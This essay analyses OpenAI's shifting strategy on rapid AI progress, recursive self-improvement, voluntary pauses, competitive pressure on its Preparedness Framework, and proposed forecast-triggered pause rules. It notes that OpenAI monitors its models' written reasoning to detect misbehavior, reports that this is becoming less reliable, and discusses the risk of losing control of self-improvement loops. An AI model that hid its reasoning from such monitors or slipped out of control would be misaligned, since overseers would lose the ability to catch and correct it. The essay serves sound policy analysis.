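OpenAI had earlier described only one scenario, but its November 2025 recommendations set out two schools of thought. In one, AI spreads like earlier technologies, and society and ordinary regulation can adapt. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads at a speed humanity has never seen, and ordinary regulation can't do much. OpenAI said the AI of that time roughly fit the first, and recommended working closely with several governments if the second turned out to be right.

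In its March strategy, OpenAI described the discontinuous world as something it used to believe in, but here it treats very rapid change as a real possibility that calls for different policies. It still doesn't say what observation would show that such change had begun.

OpenAI says only that safety research could help the world decide whether "the whole field should slow development" as AI approaches recursive self-improvement. It does not promise to slow its own development. It is firmer about superintelligence, saying that obviously no one should deploy it without being able to align and control it. But a model can do a great deal of AI research before anyone would call it superintelligent, and a company can use it for that research without deploying it to customers.

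On the same page, OpenAI said it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The wave of mathematical results in 2026, many of them from OpenAI's own models, went far beyond that forecast. OpenAI had warned that it could be wrong, but an error this large is a problem for any plan that uses forecasts to decide when to prepare safeguards, especially since OpenAI underestimated progress, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

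In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki expects jumps at least as large as those of the previous three years, and has a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at this speed into recursive self-improvement. He promises that OpenAI will unilaterally withhold further scaling "as needed", and argues that companies must scale only as far as their confidence in safety allows. OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning to detect misbehavior, but he reports that its tests show this is becoming less reliable. He expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress in general.

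He doesn't say how much confidence is enough, or who at OpenAI would decide that there was too little. Fortune quotes the company as saying that people still decide "whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", but the quote doesn't explain how they should decide. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that OpenAI published the essay on the same day as its figures on faster research, three days after it released Astra.

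### Has OpenAI abandoned its 2025 view?

The jumps Pachocki expects in the essay are compatible with steady scaling, though the essay can look like a return to the discontinuous world. He regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made in the course of scaling. He also wants to build the case for safety one model at a time, using AI systems to study the alignment of their successors.

In March 2025, OpenAI concluded from the continuous view that deployment helps safety. Pachocki has changed that conclusion. He accepts that companies learn from each system, but he doubts that they are learning fast enough, and he sees that as a reason to limit scaling even if no single model departs from the trend. OpenAI said in its 2025 strategy that it was open to updating its approach, but the strategy did not lead readers to expect this change. His position is closer to the company's 2023 post, in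 which OpenAI expected that developers might need to slow down at critical moments.

So OpenAI still assumes that AI progress will be continuous, but it is much less reassured by that than it once was. In December 2026, Altman called for limits on how fast and how far self-improvement could go, which is consistent with this reading.

Pachocki doesn't think voluntary restraint will be enough. He wants governments to turn commitments such as the Preparedness Framework into mandatory safety standards for continued development, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. In the joint statement reproduced by Clark, signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including chief scientists and co-founders, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their request suggests that they don't yet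 have a reliable way to slow it down.

### Would a promise survive competition?

A company that reserves the right to decide when to stop will have to decide under strong pressure to continue. Stopping would mean giving up an advantage if its own models have suddenly become much better, or falling further behind if a rival's have. Pachocki describes this pressure at OpenAI. He says the company directs its research towards self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, even though he doesn't think a great acceleration is the right choice for the research community as a whole.

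OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 are evidence that it will make some sacrifices. But a six-month halt would give rivals 13 times as long to pull ahead as a two-week pause, so the pauses are only weak evidence that OpenAI would stop for that long.

Competition can also weaken written thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed it to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas its earlier policy had ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. The clause itself is narrower, letting OpenAI relax its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released or built such a model without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, say publicly that it is doing so, and remain more protective than the rival.

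That reasoning makes sense for misuse. If a criminal can already get instructions for an attack from one model, a second model that gives the same instructions adds little danger. The reasoning makes much less sense for self-improvement, yet OpenAI's clause covers all its categories. If each company running an uncontrolled self-improvement loop has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of it, the chance of a disaster is 5 per cent with one such company and 9.75 per cent with two. The second company nearly doubles the risk, even though the first was already acting recklessly.

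Google makes this distinction, at least partly. It considers what rival models can do when deciding how strong its safeguards against misuse must be, but does not list rivals among the considerations for safeguards on AI that accelerates or automates research. It does allow itself to match others' security. It recommends a very high level of security for a model that could automate a research team, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it, and may settle for less if it judges its existing protection adequate.

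The LessWrong critic proposes taking the decision away from OpenAI, which would halt when an independent body found that a model's time horizon at 50 per cent success had passed two months. This limit would be clearer than "several months" of "generational" progress, and harder to reinterpret under pressure. But measuring it would need tasks that take a skilled person around 350 working hours, and METR's evaluators already find research abilities harder to measure as models improve. A model could also be dangerous well below the limit if it suddenly became excellent at one thing.

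The best argument for discretion is that nobody can write a threshold for an ability nobody has imagined, and even familiar tests become less informative over time. OpenAI had to retire one of its self-improvement tests because models were scoring too close to the maximum, and another because some of its problems turned out to be unsolvable under the test conditions. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects this was partly because it had seen some of the flaws in training. Shah's objection to committing to detailed responses in advance is strong here, because a company that followed an outdated rule to the letter could miss a danger the rule didn't anticipate.

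A rule can require a pause without describing the danger. A company could record a forecast before each large training run and commit to stopping if the result exceeds it by a set amount, whatever ability caused the surprise. Its experts would still use their judgement to investigate, but the model would be idle while they did. OpenAI already uses a rule like this on a small scale. Its monitoring system alerts the staff responsible when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

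Neither company has a rule that would stop work if its next model exceeded forecasts. Such a rule would sometimes stop work over a harmless surprise, and a company could weaken it by deliberately setting its forecasts too high. Having an outside auditor keep the forecasts could discourage that. A false alarm that took two weeks to resolve would be about as disruptive as the pause OpenAI accepted in the summer of 2026.
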